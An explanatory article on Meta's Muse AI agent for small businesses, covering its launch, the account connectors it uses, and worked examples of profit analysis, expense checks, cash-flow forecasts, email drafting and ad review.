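# Meta's Muse for Small Business: what it does, how it works and how far it can run a business

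## What Muse is and what Meta launched for small businesses

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent, which carries out requests made in ordinary language, such as sending an email or booking a trip. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026 as a consumer product. On 29 September it added Muse for Small Business, a set of features for people who run small firms. An owner can link Muse to the firm's advertising, sales and bookkeeping accounts and ask it to look for problems, draft plans and campaigns, and sort email.

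Hale (2026) went further in *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business*, published on the technology site TechRadar a day later. (SMBs are small and medium-sized businesses.) In the headline, Hale described Muse as an AI that can "run your business for you" and asked whether anyone will actually need it. Running a business involves much more than drafting a campaign, and where Muse falls between the two depends first on what an agent does that a chatbot doesn't.

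### Agents and chatbots

An AI agent is an AI system that can use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks as well as answer questions. Chatbots and agents like Muse are both built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write and reason in everyday language. The Associated Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) illustrates the difference with an email. A chatbot can help word a reply to a coworker, while an agent can "theoretically" receive the coworker's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the response without being told each step. Ortutay's "theoretically" is a fair hedge, since every extra step is another chance for something to go wrong.

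Muse looks like a text thread. Users can name it, give it an avatar and change how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, which also describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes how the user gives Muse a task, or a larger goal that Muse first helps to plan. Muse then works in a browser on its own cloud computer, where it can open pages, fill in forms and negotiate on the user's behalf. It keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts the user when something changes or when it needs consent, for example before it sends an email or buys something. It also remembers details from earlier conversations and makes unprompted suggestions.

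All of that is Meta's account of its own product. The launch post gives no figures for the results it mentions, such as selling a car for more or lowering a bill. Its title calls Muse the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone". The claim to be first depends on the words "built for everyone", because people were already using personal agents. Axios mentions one called OpenClaw, which Meta's Summer Yue had given access to her email.

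Muse is for people aged 18 and over. At launch, they could use it through its iPhone and Android apps, on the web or in WhatsApp. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse gains voice and avatars in the US* that spoken conversation arrived on 5 November on phones, the web and the Mac, for US users only, and that Muse can work on a task in the background while the user is still talking. Meta's examples were cooking and interview practice, but voice seems just as useful for a shopkeeper whose hands are full. Diaz (2026) reported in *AI on your wrist?* that Muse came to the Apple Watch and watches running Google's Wear OS a week later.

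### Which model runs it

Meta uses the name Muse for both the agent and the family of language models it runs on, which makes its announcements easy to misread. The model at launch was Muse Spark 1.3. Meta wrote only "Muse Spark" in its launch text, but in the copy of Meta's *Introducing Muse* on the press-release service WebWire, those words link to Meta's page on version 1.3. The timing also fits, since Meta released that version on 2 September, six days before the agent. In Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang said the update was helping to pave the way for products such as personal agents.

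Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published weeks later on 12 October, introduced a stronger model of the same name as part of the company's most capable series. It stated that the model "will soon power experiences" in Muse, starting with subscribers. Meta also said it would use Muse Wonder to develop specialized models and bring those to all users later. As of early December, it was unconfirmed whether Muse Wonder had replaced the earlier model, even for subscribers.

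Small-business owners on the free and paid plans may get agents of different ability under the same name, and a review from September describes Muse on the older model. Meta emphasizes two qualities in Muse Wonder that are also useful for business work. "Active Memory" is its name for carrying context across conversations and retrieving what is relevant to the task. "Active Focus" means pursuing a difficult goal by trying other approaches when one fails, asking for clarification, and checking in before important actions. The tests Meta describes include legal, financial and health tasks and long software projects. A model that does well on those tests is probably better at a shop's accounts too, but they don't measure that directly.

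### From the March memo to the September launch

Muse for Small Business came out of an initiative called Meta Small Business, which was then about six months old. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the initiative in a post to employees, which *Meta Launches Small Business AI* (Bowling, 2026) dates to 25 March 2026. According to OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg launches Meta Small Business*, he made it a company-wide priority, with the aims of supporting entrepreneurship and getting more people to use AI, and invited product managers, designers and engineers to work on it. Three of Meta's most senior executives were to lead it, including the president and vice chairman, Dina Powell McCormick, and the head of product, Naomi Gleit. Zuckerberg wrote that AI should make it "easier than ever for people to build new businesses".

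Meta also has a simpler commercial reason to focus on small businesses. Its rivals in AI have concentrated on selling to large companies, while more than 250 million small businesses already use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Meta therefore needs to persuade existing users to hand over some work rather than find new customers.

Meta's first big product after the memo was a different agent, the Meta Business Agent, which talks to a firm's customers. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes worldwide in June, at its Conversations event in London. According to Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026), the agent answers questions about the business, recommends products from the catalog, books appointments, sorts incoming leads and closes sales, and the owner decides when a human should step in. It works on WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, according to The Trending PH's *Meta Launches AI Business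 Agent Globally, Offers Virtual Assistant for Every Business* (2026). Meta wrote that more than one million businesses were "already using" a Business Agent, while The Trending PH describes the same million as testing earlier versions of Meta's chatbots. This figure does not measure how many firms use Muse.

The Meta Business Agent answers a business's customers, while Muse helps the owner. At a bakery, for example, the Business Agent can reply to a customer who writes at eleven at night to ask whether a cake contains nuts. The next morning, the baker can ask Muse which cakes sold last month and what to advertise next.

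Meta's plans make this distinction less clear, however. The Business Agent can already give some owners a morning briefing on the chats they missed, and Meta wrote in June that it would in future "help run all your day-to-day operations", with market research, product insights, calendar tools and intelligence on competitors. That description of the Business Agent is closer to TechRadar's "run your business for you" than Meta's one-sentence pitch for Muse is. Meta is developing both agents toward the same job, the Business Agent starting from customers' messages and Muse from the owner's to-do list, so an owner could reasonably wonder which one is meant to become the manager.

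In a 6,500-word essay in August, Zuckerberg predicted that everyone would have a capable personal agent working around the clock on their health, career, finances and more, as well as the tools to create new businesses. Critics derided the essay as fantastical, as Ortutay noted. Then, on 19 August, Meta released a Mac app for its existing assistant, Meta AI, aimed at creators and small firms. According to Axios' *Meta's new Mac app helps influencers and small biz harness AI*, businesses that use Meta's advertising tools could see what was working and what wasn't, and could connect business email, calendars and documents from Google Workspace. Meta suggested prompts for the app, including one for users to ask which Instagram content had done best over the past month and what to change, and to request a new report every Monday.

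That app predated Muse but already offered to connect a business's accounts, find out what works and send a regular report, which is a good part of what Meta later pitched with Muse. Muse, launched on 8 September, is an agent that can also act on the findings, with its own browser and permission to send, buy and book. *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026) reports that Muse reached Canada ten days after the United States.

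### What Meta added on 29 September

The small-business launch consisted of skills and connectors. A skill is a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task. A connector lets Muse read from another service, and sometimes act in it. *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes connectors to a firm's Facebook and Instagram accounts and to outside services for things like bookkeeping, payments and online shops. Muse also supports custom connectors for services Meta doesn't cover. *Meta introduces Muse as personal AI agents face growing competition* (The Rundown) reports that Muse can write these itself if the service has an API, which lets other programs send it requests, or a command line interface, which lets it be operated by typed commands. Many small firms depend on an obscure booking or stock system, and custom connectors could matter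 more to them than connectors to well-known services.

Muse for Small Business is the same agent as Muse with additional resources, such as sales data, although the headline *Meta now has a version of Muse just for small businesses* (Bell, 2026) makes it sound like a separate product. An owner who already uses Muse to plan a holiday can also ask it about last month's sales.

Without the connectors, Muse has only the information the owner gives it or that it finds on the web. With them, Pogorelec explains, it has information about what the business sells, how the brand communicates and what customers ask. The suggested tasks use this information. Muse can analyze sales, campaigns and social activity to draft a growth plan, and check the finances for unusual expenses. It can also identify which ads and posts are doing well before drafting a new campaign, flag emails that need an answer and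 draft replies. Meta promises that Muse won't publish, send or spend anything without the owner's approval.

Almost all of those tasks produce a draft or a list for the owner to review, and none involves deciding what to stock, whom to hire or what to charge. Even Canva, a partner company that gains from the connection and so has every reason to praise Muse, praised it for help with getting started. Cameron Adams, the design service's chief product officer, said Muse can help people "start to organise" their ideas and turn an early one into something editable and ready to share.

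Muse for Small Business is available in the United States and Canada. *Meta Launches Muse for Small Business in Canada* (Quintet, 2026) reported the Canadian launch on the same day as the American one. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) later reported, on 7 December, that the personal Muse agent was rolling out across the EU. This doesn't mean that European owners will also get the business connectors.

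### The pitch and the headlines

Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026), the announcement of 29 September, describes Muse for Small Business as an agent that "works in the background to help your small business reach its goals". Two other descriptions go further. In the Fox Business summary accompanying Revell's *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses* (2026), Muse drafts ad campaigns, analyzes social media figures and manages calendars "all autonomously", and Hale described it as running the business. Both fit poorly with Meta's promise that Muse will ask before it publishes, sends or spends anything. Meta is roughly describing an agent that can do much of the work on its own but leaves the decision to someone else.

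Hale's other question, whether anyone will need it, is harder to dismiss. Ortutay ended the Associated Press report on the consumer launch with nearly the same one: will people actually use it? For small firms, Meta answered with a customer, the grocer Tom Mulholland, who works 65 hours a week and said that Muse is taking over a few of his roles. It's easy to see why he would want an agent, and the need is surely common among people who do the buying, the books and the advertising themselves. But Meta chose him, and a company launching a product picks a customer who is happy with it. We also can't tell from "a few of his roles" how many hours Muse saves him. His account supports the modest reading of the launch, in which Muse takes some tasks off an overworked owner who still runs the shop.

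## Connecting a business's accounts and records

Muse needs information about how the shop is doing before it can take over work from an owner like Mulholland. Few small firms keep that information in one place. Orders may be in an online shop system, card payments with a payment company and supplier bills in the bookkeeping software, so Muse needs access to each.

### From sign-in to records

The owner connects a service by picking it in Muse's connectors section and signing in. *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe* (Cross, 2026) reports that each connection uses OAuth, a common way to give one program limited access to an account in another.

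OAuth lets the owner connect an account to Muse without sharing the password. Many small firms run their online shops on Shopify, for example. In a typical OAuth sign-in, the owner logs in on Shopify's own page, which then lists the permissions Muse is requesting, such as reading orders. If the owner clicks "Allow", Shopify issues a digital pass (an "access token") that works only for those permissions. Muse uses the pass whenever it requests records, and the owner can cancel it later without changing the Shopify password.

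These passes eventually expire. Optimizely, a marketing software company, warns that users of its own connectors may then need to sign in again. Lovable, a service for building apps, renews the passes automatically, but users have to reconnect an account after revoking access. Muse's connections probably lapse in similar ways, so an owner who gets a sales report every Monday should check occasionally that it still covers every account.

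According to Meta, the credentials for connected services stay on the Secure VM, the separate cloud computer on which each user's Muse runs. Muse can use them there without seeing them. This protects the login, but not necessarily the business data that Muse fetches with it.

Once an account is connected, Muse can fetch records when a task needs them. If the owner asks about September's sales, Muse can request the orders between two dates and work from the list that comes back. Sheasha, a vice president in Meta's AI division, explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that Meta built its first connectors with the companies that run each service and wrote a skill for each connector. The skill covers what to do with the records that the connector retrieves.

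### Read and write access

Read access lets Muse look at records, while write access also lets it add, change or delete them. According to Meta, users choose how much access Muse gets to each app they connect. With email, for example, they decide whether Muse can only read messages or also send them.

Shopify's connector for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has 24 tools, according to Anthropic's connector directory. Some only read data, such as those that list orders or look up stock levels. Others can create a product or discount, or set a stock level. Muse's Shopify connector may have a different set, but these tools show how much an online shop can let an agent change.

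If Muse misreads a record, it gives the owner a wrong answer, but a mistake in changing a record can also affect customers. For example, if Muse sets the stock of a sold-out teapot to 40, customers can pay for teapots the shop doesn't have. Meta promises that Muse will get approval before publishing, sending or spending, but it's unclear whether correcting a stock count falls under any of those.

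So it makes sense to check what a connector can change before allowing it. In *AI Connectors*, Harvard's IT department tells staff to review the permissions a connector requests and the actions it can perform, and to ask for a review of any connector the university hasn't yet approved. A shop with five employees usually has no IT department to do that review. Foroudian (2026), in *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations*, suggests that owners start with two or three read-only tools, which seems like good advice. Most of the tasks Meta suggests, like finding unusual expenses or working out which posts did well, need only read access.

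### Which services connect

Meta's own services supply information about a firm's audience and advertising. For nearly everything else, Muse depends on other companies.

| What Muse can draw on | Services |
| --- | --- |
| Audience, posts and advertising | Instagram professional accounts, Facebook Pages, Meta ad accounts |
| Orders, stock and customer payments | Shopify, Stripe |
| Bookkeeping | QuickBooks |
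| Designs and brand templates | Canva, Figma |
| Stored files | Dropbox, Box |
| Team messages, notes, projects and meetings | Slack, Notion, Asana, Zoom, Granola |
| Marketing emails and sales leads | Klaviyo, HighLevel |
| Software code | GitHub |

Some of these appear in more sources than others. Canva, QuickBooks, Shopify, Slack and Stripe are in the lists by Pogorelec, Cross, Foroudian and Hutchinson (2026), the last in *Meta launches Muse AI for SMBs*. Quintet also names Shopify and QuickBooks for Canada. Of these four lists, only Foroudian's includes Asana, Klaviyo, Granola and HighLevel, and only Hutchinson's includes GitHub. An owner who depends on one of those five may want to check that Muse offers it before paying for a subscription.

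The list is also clearer about which accounts Muse can reach than about what it can do with them. "Connects to Zoom" could mean that Muse schedules calls, reads their transcripts or both. A bakery that wants a summary of last week's supplier call needs Muse to read the transcript, so a connector that only schedules calls won't help.

### What Canva, Intuit and Shopify offer

Canva's connector can almost certainly write data as well as read it. In the statement that Pogorelec quotes, Canva's product chief also said that users' favorite templates and tools would be available in their conversations with Muse. Muse has to create or change a design to turn an early idea into something editable with them. The risk is low, since the worst likely result is a bad draft that the owner has to delete.

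On 6 October, a week after the small-business launch, Adams (2026), in *How Meta's Muse aids Intuit's push into small business banking*, reported on a partnership that embeds Muse in QuickBooks, Intuit's bookkeeping software. The partnership aims to give entrepreneurs fast access to financial services and payments. Owners can bring QuickBooks records into Muse or use Muse inside QuickBooks.

It is still unclear whether Muse can change an entry in the books. Cross describes it checking expenses against invoices stored in Box or Dropbox "before marking them reconciled", which would require write access. Foroudian writes that Muse can't close the books, meaning finalize the accounts for a period. They could both be right if Muse can mark single expenses reconciled but can't complete the month's accounts. Cross doesn't describe trying this, though, so the evidence that Muse can mark expenses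 is weak. The question matters because people have little reason to recheck an expense marked reconciled, so marking one wrongly can be worse than leaving it unchecked.

Shopify has two different links with Muse, one for shoppers and one for store owners. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* describes the first, which lets Muse search the products of Shopify's merchants and support purchases through Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service. This may bring a shop new customers, but it doesn't give the owner's Muse the shop's order history. The owner has to connect the store itself for that. The uses Cross describes for a connected store only involve reading its data, such as comparing sales with an earlier period and checking stock against the speed of sales to find products that need a promotion.

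Stripe, which processes payments for businesses, has a similar split. Its announcement about Muse concerns Link, its payment service for shoppers, which Muse can use to buy things once the user approves the total. A business that connects its Stripe account instead gives Muse records of its customers' payments. A shopkeeper might use both, having Muse buy packaging through Link and then look up the week's takings in Stripe.

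### Services Meta doesn't cover

A firm whose software isn't on Meta's list can use a custom connector instead.

Bland, whose service lets AI agents make phone calls, has published instructions that show how this works. The user asks Muse to connect Bland, then enters an API key in a secure prompt. The key is a long code that identifies the account to Bland, much like a password for programs. Alternatively, Muse can show the user a link and a short code. The user opens the link, signs in and approves the request, and Muse then collects the key. Bland advises users to confirm that Muse has saved the key before they ask it to call anyone. Users can revoke the key later in Bland's settings.

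These instructions also show that a custom connector can use an API key, so Cross's statement that each connection uses OAuth is too broad. It may hold for the built-in connectors. Some services issue keys that give access to the whole account, with no list of permissions to choose from, so the owner may not be able to limit the connection to read-only access.

Bland also lists the browser on the Secure VM as a way to connect. Muse can use it to work with a website much as a person would, which helps when an old booking system has no API. The browser is probably slower than a connector and less reliable, since a redesigned page can disrupt it.

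Bland doesn't find the Model Context Protocol (MCP) among the ways Muse can connect. MCP is a shared standard for linking AI systems to outside tools, and many software companies already support it. If Bland is right, a company can't simply reuse an MCP link it built for other agents, and Muse has to use the company's ordinary API.

Cross also describes a partner program at muse.ai/platform through which software companies can build their own plug-ins for Muse. The maker of a booking system for hairdressers, for example, could build one plug-in for all its customers, so no salon would need to deal with API keys. Cross doesn't give the terms for joining or say whether Meta checks what each plug-in can read and change.

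A connector from the software's maker should also be more accurate than one Muse has written, because the maker knows what every field means, while Muse has to work it out from the documentation. Muse might, for example, read a stock system's prices as dollars when they are stored in cents, making every price a hundred times too high. A smaller error, such as reading the price before tax as the price after tax, would be much harder to notice.

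### Which product made the most profit?

Even when every connector works, the records have to fit together. Suppose a gift shop owner asks Muse which product made the most profit last month. The shop sold 200 candles at $20 each and 300 bars of soap at $10 each. It pays its suppliers $14 for a candle and $4 for a bar of soap.

Muse can get the number of sales, the prices, and any discounts and refunds from Shopify. It also needs the cost of each item, which may be in Shopify if the owner has filled it in, or otherwise in the supplier bills in QuickBooks. Stripe has the card fees, and the Meta ad account has the amount the shop spent on advertising. Leaving out fees and refunds to keep the sums short, profit is the number sold multiplied by the difference between price and cost. Soap wins, but small changes to the records give a different answer:

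| How Muse calculates the profit | Candles | Soap | Apparent winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete records, each sale counted once | $1,200 | $1,800 | Soap |
| Cost of candles missing and treated as zero | $4,000 | $1,800 | Candles |
| 100 candle sales counted in both Shopify and Stripe | $3,200 | $1,800 | Candles |
| Complete records, minus $900 spent on soap ads | $1,200 | $900 | Candles |

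Missing costs are probably the most common problem, because a shop can sell a product without recording what the product cost. When a cost is missing, Muse should report that it can't calculate that product's profit. If it treats the blank as zero, it will overstate the profit and recommend the product with the worst records.

Double counting can happen when an owner records the same sale in two places. Suppose a hotel orders 100 of those candles by phone. The owner sends the hotel a Stripe payment link for $2,000, then enters the order in Shopify to keep the stock count right. If Muse adds the two payment records together but takes the number of candles from Shopify, it counts the revenue twice and the cost of the candles once, which overstates profit by $2,000. QuickBooks may have a third record, from when Stripe paid the money into the bank. That record is harder to match because payment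 companies often combine several sales into one deposit and subtract their fees.

Supplier bills can also distort profit figures. If the shop bought 500 candles last month for $7,000 and Muse subtracts the whole bill from that month's candle sales, candles appear to have lost $3,000, because the bill includes 300 candles that are still on the shelf. Soap still ranks first, so the owner may never notice the error.

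Soap made more than candles before advertising costs were subtracted, and candles made more afterward, so the advertising row in the table isn't an error. An owner could reasonably mean either figure by "profit", so Muse should ask which one, or at least state which one it used.

A good skill could prevent some of these mistakes, for instance by telling Muse to take sales from Shopify and only fees from Stripe. But that rule wouldn't suit a shop that also takes payments in Stripe without entering them in Shopify, so the right rule depends on how the particular business keeps its records. The owner can explain this to Muse when connecting the accounts, and can also ask it to show its total sales alongside the answer, to compare with Shopify's report. In the hotel example, Muse's total would be $9,000, while Shopify's report for the month would show $7,000.

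## Growth plans, bookkeeping and email

An owner can ask Muse a narrow question, such as which product made the most profit, or give it a broader goal. Foroudian's examples of goals are "run my business" and "find new customers". A goal can take months; the news site SecurityWeek gives the examples of setting up a new business and a yearlong exercise plan.

### From a goal to a list of tasks

Meta writes that once there is a plan, Muse helps people coordinate their time and resources, then "advances the work on its own". Muse also monitors progress, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

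Here is how "find new customers" might go for the gift shop that sells candles and soap. The details are invented, but the steps follow Meta's description.

| Step | What Muse could do | What the owner does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather context | Look up who bought what over the past year | Explain what the records leave out |
| Propose a plan | Suggest selling to hotels, since one has already ordered 100 candles | Accept, change or reject the plan |
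| Work in the background | List 30 hotels nearby and draft an email to each | Nothing yet |
| Ask for consent | Show the drafts | Edit them and approve the ones to send |
| Report progress | Track the replies and flag any that need an answer | Agree prices and delivery dates |

"Run my business" is a much harder goal to plan for because it leaves out what the owner wants. Opening on Sundays might raise profit, but it would take away the owner's only day off. A more useful goal would be "raise profit by $500 a month by March without opening on Sundays". The shop makes $6 on each candle and each bar of soap, so it would need about 84 more sales a month. With that target, the owner can tell from any progress report whether the plan is working.

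Owners can also set up work that keeps running in the background, as Hutchinson reported at the small-business launch. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said then that plumbers, grocery store owners and farmers were already using Muse to find efficiencies, though his examples don't show how much time anyone saved.

Silence from a background task is hard to interpret. If Muse hasn't reported any unusual expenses for a month, there may have been none, or the connection to QuickBooks may have lapsed. An owner can ask for a short weekly report that includes the number of bills Muse checked, even when there is nothing to flag. Meta also gives users a record of everything Muse has done and plans to do. Checking the planned steps early can keep Muse from spending a week researching hotels the shop couldn't supply.

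### The Ideas tab

Foroudian also describes an Ideas tab that suggests content, campaigns and ways to improve how the business works. The trade site Social Media Today reported that Meta was developing a library of ideas based on how people use the app, since new users may not know where to begin. The tab is probably a version of that library.

If so, its suggestions may lean toward whatever is already popular. Meta says business owners most often ask Muse which of their ads are working, according to *Meta outlines Muse AI use cases for businesses* (Hutchinson, 2026). Ideas drawn from those requests would tend to be about advertising, which Meta also sells. A shop whose main problem is late deliveries might see few ideas about them, so the owner should ask about deliveries directly.

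### Drafting a growth plan

Muse drafts a growth plan by combining a firm's sales figures with the results of its campaigns and social media posts. Even a mediocre draft could be useful, because these figures come from several services and a busy owner may never have compared them.

The hard part is working out why something sold. Say the gift shop posts a video about its soap in the week before Mother's Day, and soap sales rise by 40%. Candle sales rise by 35% in the same week without a video, so Mother's Day probably explains most of both increases. That leaves about five percentage points for the video, which is three or four bars of soap in a shop that normally sells 70 a week, and could easily be chance. A plan based only on the video and the rise in soap sales would recommend more soap videos.

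An owner can catch this kind of mistake by asking Muse what else sold better that week. It also helps to try one change at a time. If the shop starts the videos, cuts the price of soap and moves it next to the till in the same month, no analysis will show which change worked.

A plan can also fail because of something that isn't in any account. Perhaps the soap maker works alone and can make at most 350 bars a month. The shop already sells 300, so a plan to double soap sales would fail. Meta says Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, so in principle the owner has to explain the limit just once. If the soap maker later hires help, the owner would need to tell Muse, or its plans may still be based on the old limit.

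The owner still has to decide how much money to risk on the plan, and whether they even want a bigger shop.

### Finding unusual expenses

It is unclear how Muse decides which expenses are unusual. One common method is to measure how far a bill is from the average in standard deviations. (The standard deviation describes how much the bills usually vary.) Suppose packaging normally costs the shop $400 a month, with a standard deviation of $50, and this month's bill is $620:

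(620 − 400) ÷ 50 = 4.4

The bill is 4.4 standard deviations above normal. If packaging bills followed a bell curve exactly, the shop would get one this high about once in 15,000 years. Real bills are this high more often, because suppliers raise their prices and shops stock up for Christmas. The bill is worth checking, but the calculation doesn't show why it was high.

There are at least three plausible explanations. Assume the shop normally buys 800 boxes at 50 cents each.

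| Explanation | What the bill lists | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The supplier raised its price | 800 boxes at 77.5 cents | Compare the price per box with last month's |
| Someone placed a bulk order | 1,240 boxes at 50 cents | Ask who ordered them and count the boxes |
| The supplier billed for boxes it never sent | 1,240 boxes at 50 cents | Ask who ordered them and count the boxes |

Muse could identify the price rise from the bills alone, provided they list quantities. But the bulk order and the fraud produce the same bill. To tell them apart, someone has to check the stockroom, or the shop needs a reliable record of what arrived, which many small shops don't keep.

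Small choices in the method can also determine whether a bill is flagged. The calculation above compares the new bill with earlier ones. If Muse included the $620 bill in the baseline, the average of the 13 bills would rise to about $417 and the standard deviation to about $78. The bill would then be only 2.6 standard deviations above average, so a check that flags anything above three would miss it.

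Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations would catch the bill but cause more false alarms. A shop that tracks 40 kinds of expense would get about one false alarm a month at two standard deviations, and about one every year and a half at three. These figures again assume a bell curve, so the real ones would probably be higher. One false alarm a month seems acceptable for a small shop, as long as the owner doesn't start to ignore the alerts.

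This check would miss some problems at any sensible threshold. An employee who adds $40 to the packaging bill each month raises it by less than one standard deviation, and after a year the higher figure has become the normal one. The check would also miss a $400 bill paid twice, because each payment looks ordinary and only the monthly total of $800 stands out. So it makes sense to ask Muse to look for specific problems too, such as two bills with the same invoice number, a supplier whose bank details have changed, or a regular bill that didn't arrive.

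Instead of using a formula like this, Muse may have its language model read the list of expenses and pick out whatever looks odd. That could catch things the formula can't, like a gift shop's bill for dog food, but it might also flag different expenses each time it reads the same list. The owner can ask what Muse compared any flagged expense with.

### Running short of cash

Managing cash flow was also among Meta's examples at launch, according to Hutchinson. Cash flow is the movement of money into and out of the business, and it can cause trouble even in a profitable month. In this example, the gift shop starts the month with $6,000 in the bank:

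| Date | Money in | Money out | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | $2,500 from sales | $7,000 to the candle supplier | $1,500 |
| 15th | $600 from sales | $2,400 for rent and wages | −$300 |
| 25th | $1,500 from sales and $2,000 from a hotel | None | $3,200 |

The shop will have enough cash by the 25th, but it can't cover all of its rent and wages on the 15th. If Muse flags this on the 1st, the owner has two weeks to ask the hotel to pay early or the supplier to wait, and Muse could draft either email.

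To make this forecast, Muse needs the bank balance and the due date of every bill, and QuickBooks will have those only if the owner keeps it up to date. Muse also has to estimate future sales. If sales up to the 15th are 10% lower than expected, the shortfall grows from $300 to $610, so a range would be more useful than a single figure. The owner can ask Muse for a range.

Deciding whom to ask is harder to hand over. A supplier might agree to wait for payment once, but demand it in advance from then on. The owner may have a good idea of how each supplier would react, but little of that is likely to be in the books.

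### What stays with the accountant

Foroudian lists closing the books, payroll and tax filing among the jobs Muse can't do, but gives no source for those limits. Meta may change them, especially now that it has partnered with Intuit. Owners should check with Meta and Intuit before cancelling a paid service that does any of these jobs.

To close the books, someone has to check for strange expenses, match the records against the bank statement and add bills that arrived late. They also have to assign costs to the right months, so that a year's insurance paid in January isn't all counted as a January expense. They then lock the accounts to prevent accidental changes. Payroll means calculating each employee's pay, withholding the right tax and sending it to the government on time.

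Muse can fill in forms in its browser, so "can't" may only mean that Meta doesn't offer these tasks as part of the product. An owner might well be able to get Muse to open a payroll website and type in the hours, but doing so without careful checking would be a bad idea. Mistakes in payroll or taxes can lead to penalties, and the business remains responsible whoever filled in the form. A wrong growth plan is less risky because it does no harm until the owner acts on it.

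Muse could still make the accountant's job quicker. Before the end of the year, for example, the owner could ask Muse for a list of payments with no matching invoice and track down the missing invoices. An accountant who charges by the hour would otherwise bill for time spent asking for them.

### Testing Muse on a finished month

Meta warns that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails and plan*. The company expects its safety systems to make these mistakes rarer and less damaging, but the launch post gives no error rate.

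An owner can get a rough idea of how well Muse finds bookkeeping errors by testing it on a month that the accountant has already corrected. The owner gives Muse a copy of the uncorrected records, asks it to find the errors, and compares its list with the accountant's. Muse shouldn't have access to the corrected version, since it could then find the errors by comparing the two. The owner should count false alarms as well as missed errors, because an agent that flags every bill will find all the mistakes but save no time.

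A good result on one month is weaker evidence than it looks. If the accountant corrected ten errors, an agent that misses a quarter of such errors on average would still find all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). With 30 errors from several months, the chance of finding them all falls to about one in 5,600. So the owner should keep the accountant's review for at least a few months, even if Muse finds every error in the first test.

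The test should also include the kinds of errors that cost the most, because finding nine misspelled supplier names doesn't make up for missing a $7,000 bill that the shop paid twice.

### Sorting email and drafting replies

Muse may save the most time day to day on email, because the owner can check a draft instead of writing each reply.

If the gift shop gets 60 emails a day and 12 need a reply, Muse might flag 15, including 11 of the 12. If writing a reply takes four minutes and checking a draft takes a minute and a half, those 11 drafts save about 27 minutes. Dismissing each of the four unnecessary drafts takes a few seconds.

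The message Muse missed is the bigger worry. It could be a minor question from a newsletter reader or a hotel asking for another 100 candles. The owner won't find it by checking the drafts, because Muse didn't draft a reply to it. Skimming the other 45 subject lines takes about three minutes, at four seconds each, and still leaves a saving of more than 20 minutes. This seems well worth doing, at least until the owner has a sense of what Muse tends to miss. The owner can also tell Muse to flag every message from certain people, such as the landlord and the biggest customers.

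Besides tone, the owner needs to check any facts in a draft that commit the shop to something, mainly prices, dates and quantities. If a customer asks whether the shop can deliver 80 candles by Friday, Muse can look up the stock, find 90 and draft a yes. But the owner may have promised 30 of those to someone over the phone that morning. A polite, well-written draft makes this sort of error easier to miss, and once the email has gone out, the customer will expect the candles.

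Some replies also depend on how the owner wants to treat people. A customer might ask for a refund five weeks after buying a candle, though the shop's policy allows only 30 days. Muse can draft a refusal that follows the policy, but the owner might remember that this customer spends $300 there every Christmas and give the refund anyway.

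## Advertising and social media

Muse drafts ads and social media posts much as it drafts emails, and the owner checks them before they go out. Reading a draft is usually enough to judge a reply to a customer, but not an ad, which can read well and still lose money.

### From old posts to a new campaign

According to Hutchinson, the prompts Meta suggests to owners include "Analyze my Meta ads. What are my highest performing ads and why?" and a request for the best ways to improve those ads. Meta reports that many owners plan the structure of new campaigns by talking with Muse. Cross gives the example of asking Muse to review the last three Instagram campaigns, find the best-performing images and videos, and draft new text for a similar audience.

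For the gift shop, the work might divide like this:

| Step | What Muse can do | What the owner does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review past results | Collect figures from Instagram, Facebook and the ad account | Choose the period and what counts as success |
| Find what worked | Rank the posts and ads and suggest reasons | Add what the figures leave out, such as a street fair that week |
| Draft the campaign | Write the text, suggest an audience and budget, use the shop's Canva templates | Supply product photos, check prices and claims |
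| Hand it over | Show the draft | Decide whether to run it and how much to spend |
| Follow up | Report the results | Continue, change or stop the campaign |

Muse can probably collect the figures and write a decent draft without much help. Finding out which ads worked is harder, because a small shop has few sales to learn from. If two equally good ads bring in ten orders between them, one will be ahead about 75% of the time, and about a third of the time it will lead by at least seven orders to three. Muse might then model the next campaign on the leading ad, even though its lead was due to chance. Clicks give a steadier comparison because there are more of them, but some ads attract a lot of clicks from people who never buy.

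The "and why" in Meta's prompt is harder still to answer. The better ad may have had a nicer photo, mentioned a discount or run just after payday. Muse can suggest a reason, but a business needs an A/B test to find out, which shows two versions of an ad to randomly chosen groups of people. If the versions differ only in the photo, and enough people respond, the result shows whether the photo mattered.

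### Posts, images and video

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram for Meta, recommended Muse in November for coming up with ideas and discovering trends (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram chief shares Muse tips for social media managers*). Coming up with ideas seems like a good use for an agent, since the owner can reject a bad one in seconds. Trends need more care, because a shop's joke about candles might get 50,000 views, nearly all from people the shop doesn't deliver to.

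Meta has separate tools for making pictures and videos. In July, Social Media Today reported that Meta had added a model called Muse Image to its advertising tools. Advertisers can use it to restyle an ad's images to resemble existing ads, or make still images from a video. MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026) describes Ads Creative Studio, which produces different versions of a video by changing the sound, length, captions or final scene. It's unclear whether Muse can operate either tool for the owner.

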